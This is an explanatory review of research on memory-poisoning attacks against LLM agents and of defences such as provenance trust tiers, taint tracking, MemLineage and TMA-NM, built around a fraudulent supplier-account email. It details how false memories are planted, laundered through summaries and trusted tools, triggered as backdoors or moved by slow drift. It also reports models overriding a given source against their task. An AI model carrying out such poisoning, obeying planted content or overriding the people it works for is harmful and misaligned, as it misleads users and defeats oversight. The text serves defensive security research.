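Aegis has a second defence, which uses provenance to rank search results. It gives each memory a trust value according to its channel: 0 for web pages and tool results, for example, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Leaving out some smaller terms, the ranking score is:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

An untrusted memory therefore outranks one from the user's conversations if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the default weights of 0.60 for similarity (w_s) and 0.15 for trust (w_t), that margin is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32. The default setting had no measurable effect, with 31.7% of answers correct compared with 30% when the trust term was off.

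Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 widened the margin to 0.54 and raised accuracy under attack to 47.5%. It also made untrusted memories nearly impossible to retrieve. In another test, without any attack, Karunanidhi labelled as untrusted the genuine memories that contained the answers. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, because none of those memories reached the agent for any of the 120 questions. This was an extreme case, but an agent that learns a supplier's details only from email could come close to it.

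Karunanidhi concludes that a fixed bonus for trusted sources cannot implement the policy a developer wants, which is to prefer trusted evidence but use other evidence when there is nothing better. The proposed alternative is to limit how many retrieved memories can come from untrusted channels. Nobody has tested it on Aegis yet. An agent that received both 4471 and 9026 under this limit would still have to choose between them.

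### How Nous limits the weight of a claim

Singh's system, Nous, makes this choice by Bayesian updating. The size of each update depends on the claim's reliability *r*, which Nous sets to the lower of two scores:

r = min(provenance, content)

A claim's provenance score is the trust tier of the channel it arrives through, and its content score comes from its wording. Hesitant wording can lower the claim's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the tier. For example, a confidently worded false claim that scores 0.96 for content has a reliability of only 0.2 if it arrives through a channel with a tier of 0.2.

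When a claim arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the claimed value by *r* and the probability of each other value by (1 − *r*) / (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of values in the slot. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Singh tested this in a simulation without a language model. Four trusted observations established the true value, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a tier of 0.2. The table shows the percentage of 400 trials in which the false value won:

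| Method | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayesian, reliability from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bayesian, reliability limited by channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Singh gave the false claims the same trust as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time. The protection therefore came from the low trust tier that Singh had directly assigned to the channel, not from Bayesian updating itself.

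A simple case shows why the tier matters so much. The numbers here are illustrative and are not Singh's settings. Suppose the slot can hold only 4471 or 9026, the two start out equally likely, and four trusted observations of 4471 each have *r* = 0.9. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of 4471 by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so after four of them the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each false claim then multiplies the odds of 9026 by *r* / (1 − *r*):

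| Tier of the attacker's channel | Effect of each claim on the odds of 9026 | Claims needed to make 9026 more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Divides them by 4 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | None | No number is enough |
| 0.51 | Multiplies them by 1.04 | 220 |
| 0.55 | Multiplies them by 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.7 | Multiplies them by 2.33 | 11 |

Singh states that the defence holds against any number of claims when the channel's tier is 0.5 or lower, and fails above about 0.55. In the two-value case, the defence also holds at 0.5 or lower, but just above 0.5 it only delays an attacker. With these illustrative numbers, the attacker needs 220 claims at a tier of 0.51 and 50 at about 0.544, so the figure of 0.55 may reflect the size of the largest attack Singh tried.

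The bound also depends on how many values the slot contains. Under Nous's formula, a claim has no effect on the odds between two values when *r* = 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two values and about 0.17 for six. With six values, each claim from a channel with a tier of 0.2 multiplies the odds of 9026 by 1.25, so 69 claims would outweigh the four trusted observations. Since Nous adds any new value to the slot, an attacker might first send several invented account numbers to increase *n*.

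When a channel's tier is below the break-even point, a claim that arrives through it makes the agent less confident that the claim is true. In the two-value case, ten emails naming 9026 through a channel with a tier of 0.2 would leave the agent more certain of 4471 than if it had received no emails. But an email from a doubtful source is hardly evidence that the account has stayed the same, and it may be weak evidence that the account has changed. The supplier's genuine notices would have the same effect, and Singh's tests confirm that the limit causes Nous to lose true corrections. Setting the tier at the break-even point would make the agent ignore these claims instead of treating them as evidence for the old account.

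### How a claim loses its origin

Singh then sent the false claims through a tool that the agent trusted and that had read the attacker's data. The claims took on the tool's high tier, and the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

The remedy is taint tracking, which labels everything derived from untrusted content as untrusted too. When Singh gave the laundered claims the tier of their original source, the attack failed again. But Singh assigned that lower tier by hand, and Nous cannot detect that a tool's output came from an attacker. In a small demonstration with a coding assistant, Nous likewise rejected a false claim from the web that a project had moved to MongoDB, but accepted it when it came through a trusted tool.

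An agent's ordinary summaries can also launder a claim, even if the attacker didn't plan it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test with a small model in which only 8.3% of attacks succeeded immediately, but 99% of cases ended with outside content stored in a form that carried more authority. Measuring only immediate success would have made this memory look fairly safe.

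Filtering by provenance after the summary didn't work because the summary had lost the information the filter needed. Keeping the source readable in the memory's text was not enough alone, since the agent could still act on the content. A check before each action stopped the attacks, but without reliable provenance it also blocked legitimate actions that a user had confirmed. The defence needs both an accurate record of origin and a check that uses it.

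Taint tracking is harder with language models than with ordinary programs. A program that copies an account number can copy its label too, but a model may rewrite an email without keeping any of its phrases, or make a different decision because of the email without repeating any of it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, stresses that harm can come from data's influence on a model as well as from the content itself. It describes systems such as CaMeL, which limits how outside data can affect an agent's actions, and Fides, which labels data and enforces the labels while the agent runs.

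*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks outside content as it enters and leaves memory. In the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the cases in which untrusted content reached a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the cases it reported were real. Because NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, it could help an auditor trace a payment to 9026 back to the May email, but it would not have stopped the payment.

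### Tracing memories back to their sources

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that records origins when the agent writes a memory and checks them before it acts. The writer signs each memory cryptographically, and the system links it to the stored entries the model had in its context at the time. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one. The labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new memory *c* takes the least trusted label among its strongly linked parents *p*:

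label(c) = the highest label(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

The developer sets the threshold τ. If the agent's summary is strongly linked to the May email, it inherits the label "external". When the agent later proposes paying 9026, MemLineage can refuse, ask the user, or substitute an account number from a source authorized to supply one.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This keeps track of every untrusted source, but it also labels a note about office hours as untrusted if the agent wrote it with the supplier's email in its context. A second language model can estimate each entry's influence instead, which gives fewer false labels but can lose track of an untrusted source. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights fell by 30% with each rewrite: 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label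 would survive four rewrites and disappear at the fifth.

If no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the new memory as trusted. An attacker who got the judge to assign low weights could get a false claim labeled as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk and say that developers can make "untrusted" the default, which would cause more false alarms.

MemLineage was tested against three kinds of attack with scripted agents. Signatures alone stopped only the kind in which the attacker wrote to memory without a recognised key, while the full system stopped all three. In another test, live models summarised an outside document and recalled the summary in a later session. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the unprotected agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, and the agent with MemLineage never did. Twenty trials are too few to rule out occasional failures.

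### Requiring authority before an action

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that links between memories can also be laundered, and proposes a stricter system called TMA-NM. A monitor outside the language model labels each memory by the channel it came through, not its content. Memories from the user or a trusted tool can support consequential actions, such as payments. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, and outside content is not allowed to trigger actions.

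Here is how TMA-NM would handle the May email:

1. The monitor labels the claim about 9026 as untrusted when the agent stores it.
2. The agent includes the number in a summary, and the summary inherits the label. If the agent passes the number to a trusted tool, the tool's output inherits it too.
3. The agent proposes a payment to 9026, and the monitor finds that the number comes from untrusted content.
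4. The monitor allows the payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the number, or if the user gives fresh authorisation for this payment.

Two sources count as independent only if different organisations or departments control them, they have separate cryptographic identities, and they get their data from different places. Louck's example is a company's internal register and a confirmation from the bank. Two copies of one web page would not qualify. The user's authorisation covers a single payment of a specific amount to a specific account, and becomes invalid if anyone later changes those details.

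If the agent learned account number 4471 from an emailed invoice, it also needs confirmation before it can pay that account for the first time. TMA-NM doesn't give older memories extra protection, so a value becomes a trusted anchor only after someone with authority has supplied or confirmed it.

### What Louck's theorems prove

Louck models the system as a set of possible states and uses a program to check every state it can reach. The security condition is that no untrusted memory causes a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or fresh user authorisation. There are three theorems:

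- **Content and breakable links are insufficient.** A defence that relies on a memory's content, or on a link that rewriting can break, can violate the condition. The program finds a sequence in which the agent stores an untrusted claim, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- **Recording origin at writing is necessary.** If the system doesn't fix the origin when it stores a memory, the model can reach a state that violates the condition.
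- **TMA-NM's rule is sufficient.** With fixed origins and the confirmation requirement, all 3,270 reachable states satisfy the condition.

The model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck also uses the program to check that each possible step preserves security, starting from any state that satisfies a broader set of conditions. The claim that this holds for any number of memories and sessions rests partly on an argument worked out by hand.

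Louck points out that the model's rule for permitting an action is the same as the condition the program checks, so the third theorem follows almost directly from the design. It can reveal whether a sequence of permitted steps gets around the rule, but it doesn't show that real software can trace every account number to its source or that two confirmations are enough in practice.

### TMA-NM in tests

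Louck compared five approaches on eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In a direct attack, the agent stored the attacker's claim as it arrived. In a laundered attack, the claim went through a summary or trusted tool, or several planted items supported one another. The table gives percentages:

| Approach | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed automatically |
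|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Scoring content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Following links between memories | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Tracking data within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The final column covers legitimate actions based on outside information that no trusted source has confirmed. TMA-NM asks the user before taking them. How much work this creates depends on how often an agent can find two trusted sources, which Louck has not measured in real use. In another test, removing the confirmation route kept attacks at zero but cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

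A stricter content filter would not have stopped every laundered attack without also blocking legitimate actions. Louck had a language model score memories for signs of malice and tried a range of cut-offs. The only cut-off that stopped every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action, while the strictest cut-off that allowed all the legitimate actions let 25.9% of the attacks through.

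Louck also recreated four published attacks. They succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. When the monitor ran on top of Mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them, attack success fell from 50% to zero in 96 runs. The monitor kept its own record of origins, so Mem0's rewriting could not erase that record.

These zeros depend on the monitor having the right labels. In the main benchmark, it received the true origin of every memory, and a fixed rule then refused any unconfirmed value from an untrusted source. An agent in ordinary use might combine fragments from several notes into an account number whose origin the monitor can't reliably determine. Louck acknowledges this problem. One of the supporting studies traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the values.

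The comparison with MemLineage needs similar caution, because Louck tested a simplified version of that approach in which a paraphrase breaks the link between a summary and its source. Ouyang and Hou's simplest setting links the summary to everything in the model's context, so paraphrasing alone should not break the link. TMA-NM also needs information about what went into a summary before it can pass on the label. The two designs may therefore be more similar in practice than they appear in the benchmark, although TMA-NM has a stricter test for confirmation.

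TMA-NM also leaves the agent's answers largely unprotected. If a clerk asks for the supplier's account number, the agent may answer 9026, though it should say where the number came from. The clerk could then make the payment without the agent.

### When the label is correct but the claim is false

All of Louck's guarantees assume that the monitor labels each memory correctly when it arrives. This requires secure connections to trusted tools, so that nobody can impersonate them. An attacker who takes over a trusted source can still send false claims with a correct-looking label, so TMA-NM requires two confirmations.

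Louck tested this by making trusted sources confirm the attacker's value. The attack never succeeded with only one compromised source. With two independent sources compromised, it succeeded in 67% of runs, and requiring a third confirmation reduced that rate to zero. When the two compromised sources shared an owner, the success rate was also 67% if the monitor counted them separately, but zero if it detected the shared ownership.

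People can launder claims too. A clerk who believes the thief's email might type "the supplier's account is now 9026" into the conversation. The number then comes from the user, a trusted source, so TMA-NM would let the agent pay that account. The label correctly shows that the clerk supplied the number, but not that the clerk got it from the thief.

Cryptographic signatures don't prove that a memory is true either, as Saidi (2026) says in *MutMem*. The paper describes a memory system that signs changes to a memory's weight in search and to whether it is marked as suspected poison. The system never deletes a memory for looking suspicious. If it labelled the claim about 9026 as probable poison and the supplier later confirmed the account by phone, a new signed label could reverse the first, and an auditor could see both. An unauthorised edit to the database would be detectable because it would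 lack a valid signature.

In one test, Saidi added five false passages for each of 100 questions. MutMem accepted all 500 through its normal signed process, so every one had valid provenance. False passages appeared among the top five search results for 94 questions when the system ignored its poison labels, and for none when it used them. Using the labels also raised the share of correct answers under attack from 40% to 65%.

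Those labels came from a detector, however, not from the signatures. The detector looked for several memories from the same session that began with the same unusual, question-like phrase, as they did in this attack. Saidi had also adjusted the detector using the same 100 questions, so the result doesn't show how it would perform on new attacks. An attacker could avoid this check by varying the opening words.

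## Whether a fixed rule or the language model should judge

Recency, standing, agreement and origin can each settle a conflict. A developer can write such a test into the program as a fixed rule, as LEDGER does with its trust tiers, or show a language model the conflicting records and let it choose, as Mem0 does. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes rules as fast, predictable and cheap to run, and model-based management as better able to take the task into account.

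Suppose the email about account 9026 adds that the finance manager agreed to the change by phone last week. A model could look for a note of that call in the store, even if no developer had written a rule for it, but it could also accept what the email says without checking. LEDGER's rule compares two trust levels, so no wording in the email can change the outcome. However, the rule would also ignore a genuine note of the call if the note's trust level were too low. A developer can't count on a model to notice what a rule misses either, as the tests of unstated conflicts by Chao and colleagues showed.

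### LEDGER against a model with the whole history

Islam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated work histories, in which users and an assistant discussed facts such as a service's database or staging host. The facts changed over time, and documents or the assistant sometimes contradicted them. Every system passed its evidence to gpt-4.1-mini, which answered the questions. In the full-history condition, that model received all past messages and had to work out the right value itself. With Mem0, a model decided after each session which memories to add, change or delete.

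The researchers developed LEDGER while looking at its failures on five sets of histories, with 512 questions. They then ran the finished systems once on five new sets, with 526 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| System | Development histories | New histories |
|---|---|---|
| LEDGER+EP, always adding raw messages | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| LEDGER+EP, adding raw messages only if LEDGER finds no fact | 94.3 | 91.1 |
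| LEDGER | 90.9 | 88.2 |
| Model with the full history | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Model with the five most relevant messages | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Mem0 | 66.8 | 66.2 |

On the new histories, LEDGER's lead over the full-history model shrank from 8.8 points to 4.9, and the leads of the two LEDGER+EP versions from about 12 to about 8. The systems ranked in the same order as before.

The largest difference came from 67 development questions where a less trusted source had contradicted the user. LEDGER answered 62 correctly and the full-history model answered 31. LEDGER's rules kept the contradicting value from reaching the answering model, while the full-history model received both values and often gave the one from the document or the assistant. History length probably doesn't explain this difference, because the histories averaged only about 1,000 tokens. In a longer, 540-day simulation, the full-history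 model's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 70.5% as the history grew, while LEDGER's stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%.

Mem0 did worst on questions about the past, such as which database a service used in March. It answered 27 of 93 correctly, while LEDGER answered 69 and the full-history model answered 74. LEDGER's lead over Mem0 therefore doesn't show that fixed rules judge better. Mem0's main problem here was that it overwrites old values, which a system can avoid even if a model does the judging.

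### How much of the advantage comes from the rules

The 62 answers were counted as correct under an answer key that followed LEDGER's own trust policy. If the documents had been right and the users out of date, the same answers would have been wrong. Islam and colleagues don't say that they told the answering model which sources to trust, so the full-history model may have lost points for not following a ranking it was never given.

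The advantage disappeared on a benchmark that Islam and colleagues did not write. They took 210 questions from LongMemEval, 30 in each of seven categories. The full-history model and the version of LEDGER+EP that always adds raw messages both scored 74.8%, although the 95% confidence interval allows a true difference of about six points either way. LEDGER+EP used 1% of the text, which makes it much cheaper when a user asks several questions about one history. LEDGER alone scored 41.0%, mostly because the questions ask for single details from long chats, and it had not recorded those details as facts. The full-history model scored 90% on the 30 questions about information that had changed, so a model can judge ordinary updates well when it has all the messages.

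The rules also rely on a model at both ends, to extract the claims and to match each question to a slot. LEDGER failed on 47 of the 512 development questions:

- In 20 cases, the model did not match the question to the right slot, often because of a paraphrase such as "where does it publish its events" for the message queue.
- In 16, the question was about a time before the first value that the model had managed to extract.
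- In 4, the model missed an update because the message stated it indirectly.
- In 2, LEDGER had correctly held back a guess by the assistant, which left it with no answer.
- In 5, LEDGER supplied the right fact, but the answering model declined to answer.

None of the failures came from misapplying a rule. But replacing the extraction model with four hand-written text-matching rules cut LEDGER's accuracy from 90.9% to 39.5%. Even if an attacker can't change the trust ranking with persuasive text, they might still influence the model that decides what the email claims and which slot it concerns.

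*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the judge. It uses a task from MemoryAgentBench, a public benchmark, in which the facts are numbered and the highest number marks the current version. A model first turns the retrieved text into a structured list of candidates, and a separate step applies the policy for choosing among them. Splitting the work this way raised accuracy on questions that needed one fact by 10.8 points on average, and by 21 points with the longest histories (262,000 tokens). Using a rule instead of a model for the second step accounted for only 2.0 points of the average gain, and for none of the gain with the longest histories.

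LEDGER also separates extraction from judgement, which may explain part of its lead. However, the policy tested was easy, because choosing the highest number takes no judgement about sources and nobody was trying to deceive the model. The method also didn't improve results on LongMemEval. For the supplier, the structured list may be the useful part. The rest of the email can't affect a rule or model that receives only "9026, outside email, 10 May".

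### Mem0's missed updates

A model that decides which memories to change might miss needed updates as well as accept too many false claims. Mem0's errors on *HaluMem* (2025) are mostly missed updates. The benchmark lists the updates a system should have made and counts how many it made correctly, made wrongly or missed. According to *MemReader* (2026), Mem0 made 25.5% correctly, made 0.45% wrongly and missed 74.0%. A version of Mem0 that stores its memories as a graph did about the same.

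Mem0 extracted only 42.9% of the facts it should have recorded, so many of the updates probably failed before the system compared anything. These figures therefore don't show that the model considered the new facts and rejected them. The paper's own system, a model designed for extracting memories, did best and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. A model can therefore do this job well, though *MemReader* comes from that system's developers, and the test contains real changes, not attacks.

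*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) reports that Mem0 answered 48.0% of 102 synthetic questions correctly. A model that received the relevant facts directly, in an unlabelled list, scored 57.8%, but Mem0 had to find the facts as well as judge them. Mem0 did worst when a value had changed and then changed back, as it would if the supplier moved to 9026 and later returned to 4471. It answered 23.5% of those questions correctly, though the question groups are small, apparently 17 each.

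### What makes a model accept a claim

Researchers have studied how language models judge claims by giving them text that contradicts what they learned in training. The early results seemed to conflict. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the quality of the false text.

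Newer models are still easy to sway. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the false sentence, they answered only 52% and 62% correctly, so they often had no correct answer to begin with. But even for the 150 best-known subjects, each model gave the false answer 98.7% of the time.

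The models were more resistant to the false sentence when they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, though Claude still switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the best-known subjects, the rate was about 71%. Instructions had a much larger effect. When told in a 100-question test to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time.

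No model learned this supplier's account number in training, so an agent can't use its training to defend account 4471. A developer could instead instruct the agent to trust the memory store over email. Such an instruction may work less reliably than these results suggest, since Gemini 2.5 Flash always ignored a similar instruction in one of the frameworks that Xu and colleagues tested.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested which features of a false claim matter most. They added one misleading sentence to multiple-choice medical questions and counted how often a model that had been right changed to a wrong answer. Across 11 model configurations, this happened 51.5% of the time. The apparent source made a large difference:

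| How the false claim was presented | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| As a guideline, discharge note or other official document | 69.5% |
| As a plain statement of fact | 65.2% |
| As the patient's own belief | 18.5% |

False claims about exceptions to a medical rule succeeded 64.1% of the time, compared with 20.9% for irrelevant but striking details. A thief's email that cites a "revised payment procedure" has the features that worked best. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed that the original answer was still correct in only 84.3% of cases.

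Raising the reasoning setting did not reliably help. It lowered the rate from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Warning three models that the added text might be false lowered their rates by 10 to 14 points. Competing evidence helped much more. When the model also saw a true statement supporting the correct answer, along with false ones for all the other options, the average rate was 18.7%, and below 10% for the stronger commercial models. Web search cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on the hardest questions from 81.5% to 16.1%. These results give some support to showing a model the anchor next to the new claim, although these models also had medical knowledge to draw on.

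An agent choosing between 4471 and 9026 is comparing two pieces of text about a fact it never learned. Schuster, Gautam and Markert studied this situation in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), using invented people, places and organisations. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables and attributed each to a different source. Most models preferred government sources and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts, a ranking that would often help an agent.

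Every model reversed this ranking when the table from a social media account appeared twice, favoring it over the government's. Attributing one copy of the table to two accounts had much less effect, which suggests that the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Instructions to check credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Extra training reduced one small model's repetition bias by up to 79%. A thief could exploit this bias by sending the same email several times, but the repetition would not affect LEDGER's rule. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

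Longer arguments can also make a model more likely to accept false claims. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5's average belief score for the hardest set of false claims rose from 1.72 to 3.57 after one round of deceptive evidence, and to 3.91 after three.

A model's judgment can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on false statements about facts such as capital cities. Expanding the false statement into a coherent passage made every model more likely to follow it. Rephrasing the question while keeping the false statement the same could change a model's reliance on its training by up to 95 percentage points. An agent that used such a model as its judge might pay 4471 or 9026 depending on how the clerk worded the request.

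### When a model resists a true correction

Models can also be too slow to accept new information. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that new information was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for a memory system, which most needs to update facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts about films and books.

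*Task Matters* (2025) finds that the less plausible a text is, the more likely models are to rely on what they learned in training instead of the text. This protects them from absurd claims, but it can also lead them to reject a genuine correction that is surprising.

Some models override a source on purpose. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models that were supposed to stay faithful to a given source. When the source was what the study calls opposing, 65.1% of the traces from a Claude Sonnet model contained arguments for overriding it, typically on the grounds that it was misinformation. On safety and social topics, the figure was 96.7%. Overriding a source could be sensible when a user wants the truth, but the task was to represent the source. An agent that did this while updating its memory might leave out a correction from an authorised person, and its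 reasoning would look responsible to anyone who hadn't seen the original instruction.

These experiments don't give a general rate at which models accept or refuse corrections. Models usually accept a single confident claim when nothing opposes it, and they do so more often if it sounds official. They resist most when they have a well-established answer, an instruction to rely on it, or a reason to regard the claim as misinformation. The agent can't use any of these factors to determine whether account 9026 belongs to the supplier.

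### Dividing the work between them

A system can use rules for the conflicts they cover and a model for the rest. In *LatticeMind* (2026), which describes a shared memory for several agents, a program first checks for mechanical conflicts. When two claims disagree, the system chooses the one with stronger evidence, or the newer one if the evidence is equally strong. A model decides only if neither test resolves the conflict. In the supplier example, such a system would need a sound measure of evidence. If it scored the thief's email as highly as the March invoice, it would choose the account in the email because it is newer.

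Recording the decision helps, whether a fixed rule or the language model makes it. *MoM* describes 140 tests in which two reports gave different locations for an object, with nothing to show which was right until a later check settled the question. A model that reread the stored messages for every question detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but gave the right location after the check only 57.1% of the time. MoM recorded the conflict and its resolution as each occurred, and gave the right location after the check 97.9% of the time.

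The system also has to decide whether to show the answering model the rejected value. LEDGER hides it, so the answering model cannot correct a wrong decision. Vinayaka measured the effect of hiding memories by labelling them as current or outdated and then corrupting the labels. Hiding memories labelled outdated raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points across three models when the labels were perfect. With the least reliable labels tested, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points compared with showing all memories without labels.

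Most of the harm came from hiding current facts. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5 at a corruption level of 20%, hiding memories still raised accuracy by 18.0 points when the errors left outdated facts in view, but by only 4.7 points when they removed current ones. Keeping every memory in view and attaching the labels was also risky. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were right but lowered it by 11.8 points when they were least reliable, because the wrong labels misled the model.

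Vinayaka suggests testing on a sample of similar data before deciding whether to hide anything. Choosing that way gave 65.5% accuracy across levels of corruption, compared with 64.1% for always hiding and 56.9% for never hiding. The labels were corrupted at random, whereas an attacker would aim for the one label that makes 4471 look outdated.

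## What happens when the trusted memory is false

The earlier examples mostly assumed that the account on file, 4471, was the right one. Suppose instead that the thief emails the agent in February, before the supplier has sent any invoice, and gives the supplier's account as 9026. The agent stores that number. When the real invoice arrives in March with account 4471, it contradicts the record, so a system that tests new claims against its anchors treats the invoice as suspect.

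The false anchor also lets in more false information, because whatever the thief sends next agrees with it:

| Message | If 4471 is the anchor | If 9026 is the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's invoice, with account 4471 | Fits | Contradicts the anchor |
| The thief's reminder to pay account 9026 | Contradicts the anchor | Fits |
| The thief's note that account 9026 belongs to the supplier's new parent company | Concerns an account that is not on file | Fits, and adds a second false fact |

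Singh's surprise score would not help, because it measures only how much new information conflicts with stored memory. With 9026 in memory, the genuine invoice gets a high score and the thief's reminder scores close to zero.

Some rules recover from this more easily than others. Last-write-wins corrects the error as soon as the March invoice arrives, though the thief's next email undoes the correction. LEDGER also accepts the invoice if both numbers came from documents. But if a clerk has meanwhile typed 9026 into the conversation, LEDGER treats the record as a user's statement and sets aside every later invoice with the right number. Under a majority rule, the error becomes harder to correct over time, because each payment to 9026 adds another record supporting that number.

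Comparing memories can't expose the error if they are all based on it. The agent needs a source that the thief has not influenced, such as the bank. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a student project at Stanford, Arora and Menon trained an attacking program to plant memories that ranked highly in an agent's searches. The agent often retrieved the false memory but still answered correctly, because it could look up the true value with a tool.

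### How a false memory becomes an anchor

An attacker can most easily plant a false memory about something the agent has no record of, because no stored value contradicts it. In the hospital experiment by Sunil and colleagues, six legitimate records were enough to stop most attacks, but an agent has no such records for a supplier it has never dealt with.

Commercial assistants will store false memories too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) took some of the attacks that had worked in its automated tests and repeated them by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each assistant stored the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that real products are exposed, but because the attacks were chosen for having already succeeded, it doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

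In the automated tests of agents' actions, the effect of a false memory depended on the topic of the later request. Searches returned the memory for 94% to 98% of requests close to the attacker's goal, but for only 13% to 18% of distant ones. After retrieving it for a related request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it 60% of the time and Gemini 3.1 used it 89%. A false account number for a supplier could therefore remain stored and unnoticed until someone asks the agent to pay that supplier.

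Many memory systems extract and rewrite facts before storing them, but planted content can survive both steps. *MemPoison* reports success rates of up to 95% for an attack designed to survive them. The attacker joins the malicious content and a trigger phrase into one coherent statement, and makes the trigger look like a name because models tend to leave names unchanged when they rewrite text.

A trusted memory can be false without an attacker's involvement. The supplier may have misprinted its own invoice, or the model may have recorded one supplier's account number for another supplier. A record can also become false by losing a detail. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent reads it on 30 May and stores the procedure without the end date. On 13 July it follows the procedure and pays an obsolete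 account. In this example an attacker wrote the instruction, but a genuine temporary arrangement would go wrong in the same way.

A source can also become unreliable after the system has decided to trust it. If someone takes over the finance manager's login, the system trusts their messages as if the finance manager had sent them. *MemPoison* describes the same risk in workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole team, where a message from any compromised account can affect the answers everyone else gets. Locking the account stops new messages but leaves the old ones in memory. If an administrator learns in June that an intruder had access from April, they have to review everything the account added between those dates, which they can do only if the system recorded the source and date of each entry.

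Finally, the agent can create an anchor itself. After paying 9026, it may save the payment as a worked example, so next time it finds a precedent as well as the stored fact. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant records of tasks that supposedly went well, which later influence the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that agents can also produce such records without further help from the attacker, by writing up actions that poisoned memories caused. The saved payment shows only that the bank accepted it, not who received the money, but it looks like evidence because it records a success.

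### Slow drift

An attacker can also move an anchor gradually. Suppose a system accepts a new payment limit if it is within 10% of the current one. A request for a 10% rise passes, and the new limit becomes the basis for judging the next request. After eight such requests, the limit has more than doubled:

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

If the system also compared each request with the original limit, it would stop the second one, because two successive 10% rises would put the limit 21% above the original (1.1² = 1.21). Someone with authority would then have to approve any genuine rise of more than 10% above that original limit.

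An account number can't change gradually, but related facts can change one at a time. One email introduces Ms Okafor as the supplier's new contact for invoices. Another gives her email address. A third, sent from that address, gives the account as 9026. The first two emails contradict little or nothing on file, and they make the third appear to come from a known contact.

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied how attacks on agents with memory develop over time. The Regina researcher writes in Stuff that they examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attack trajectories of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, slow drift, and backdoors that stay inactive until a trigger appears. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks could pass evaluations of individual steps because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

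In some runs, the agent's behaviour became more worrying and then less so before the attack developed, so a tester who stopped at the wrong moment would have judged the agent safe. The researchers recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), adds that the study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access* and that, because its attacks were constructed, it cannot show how common such attacks are in practice.

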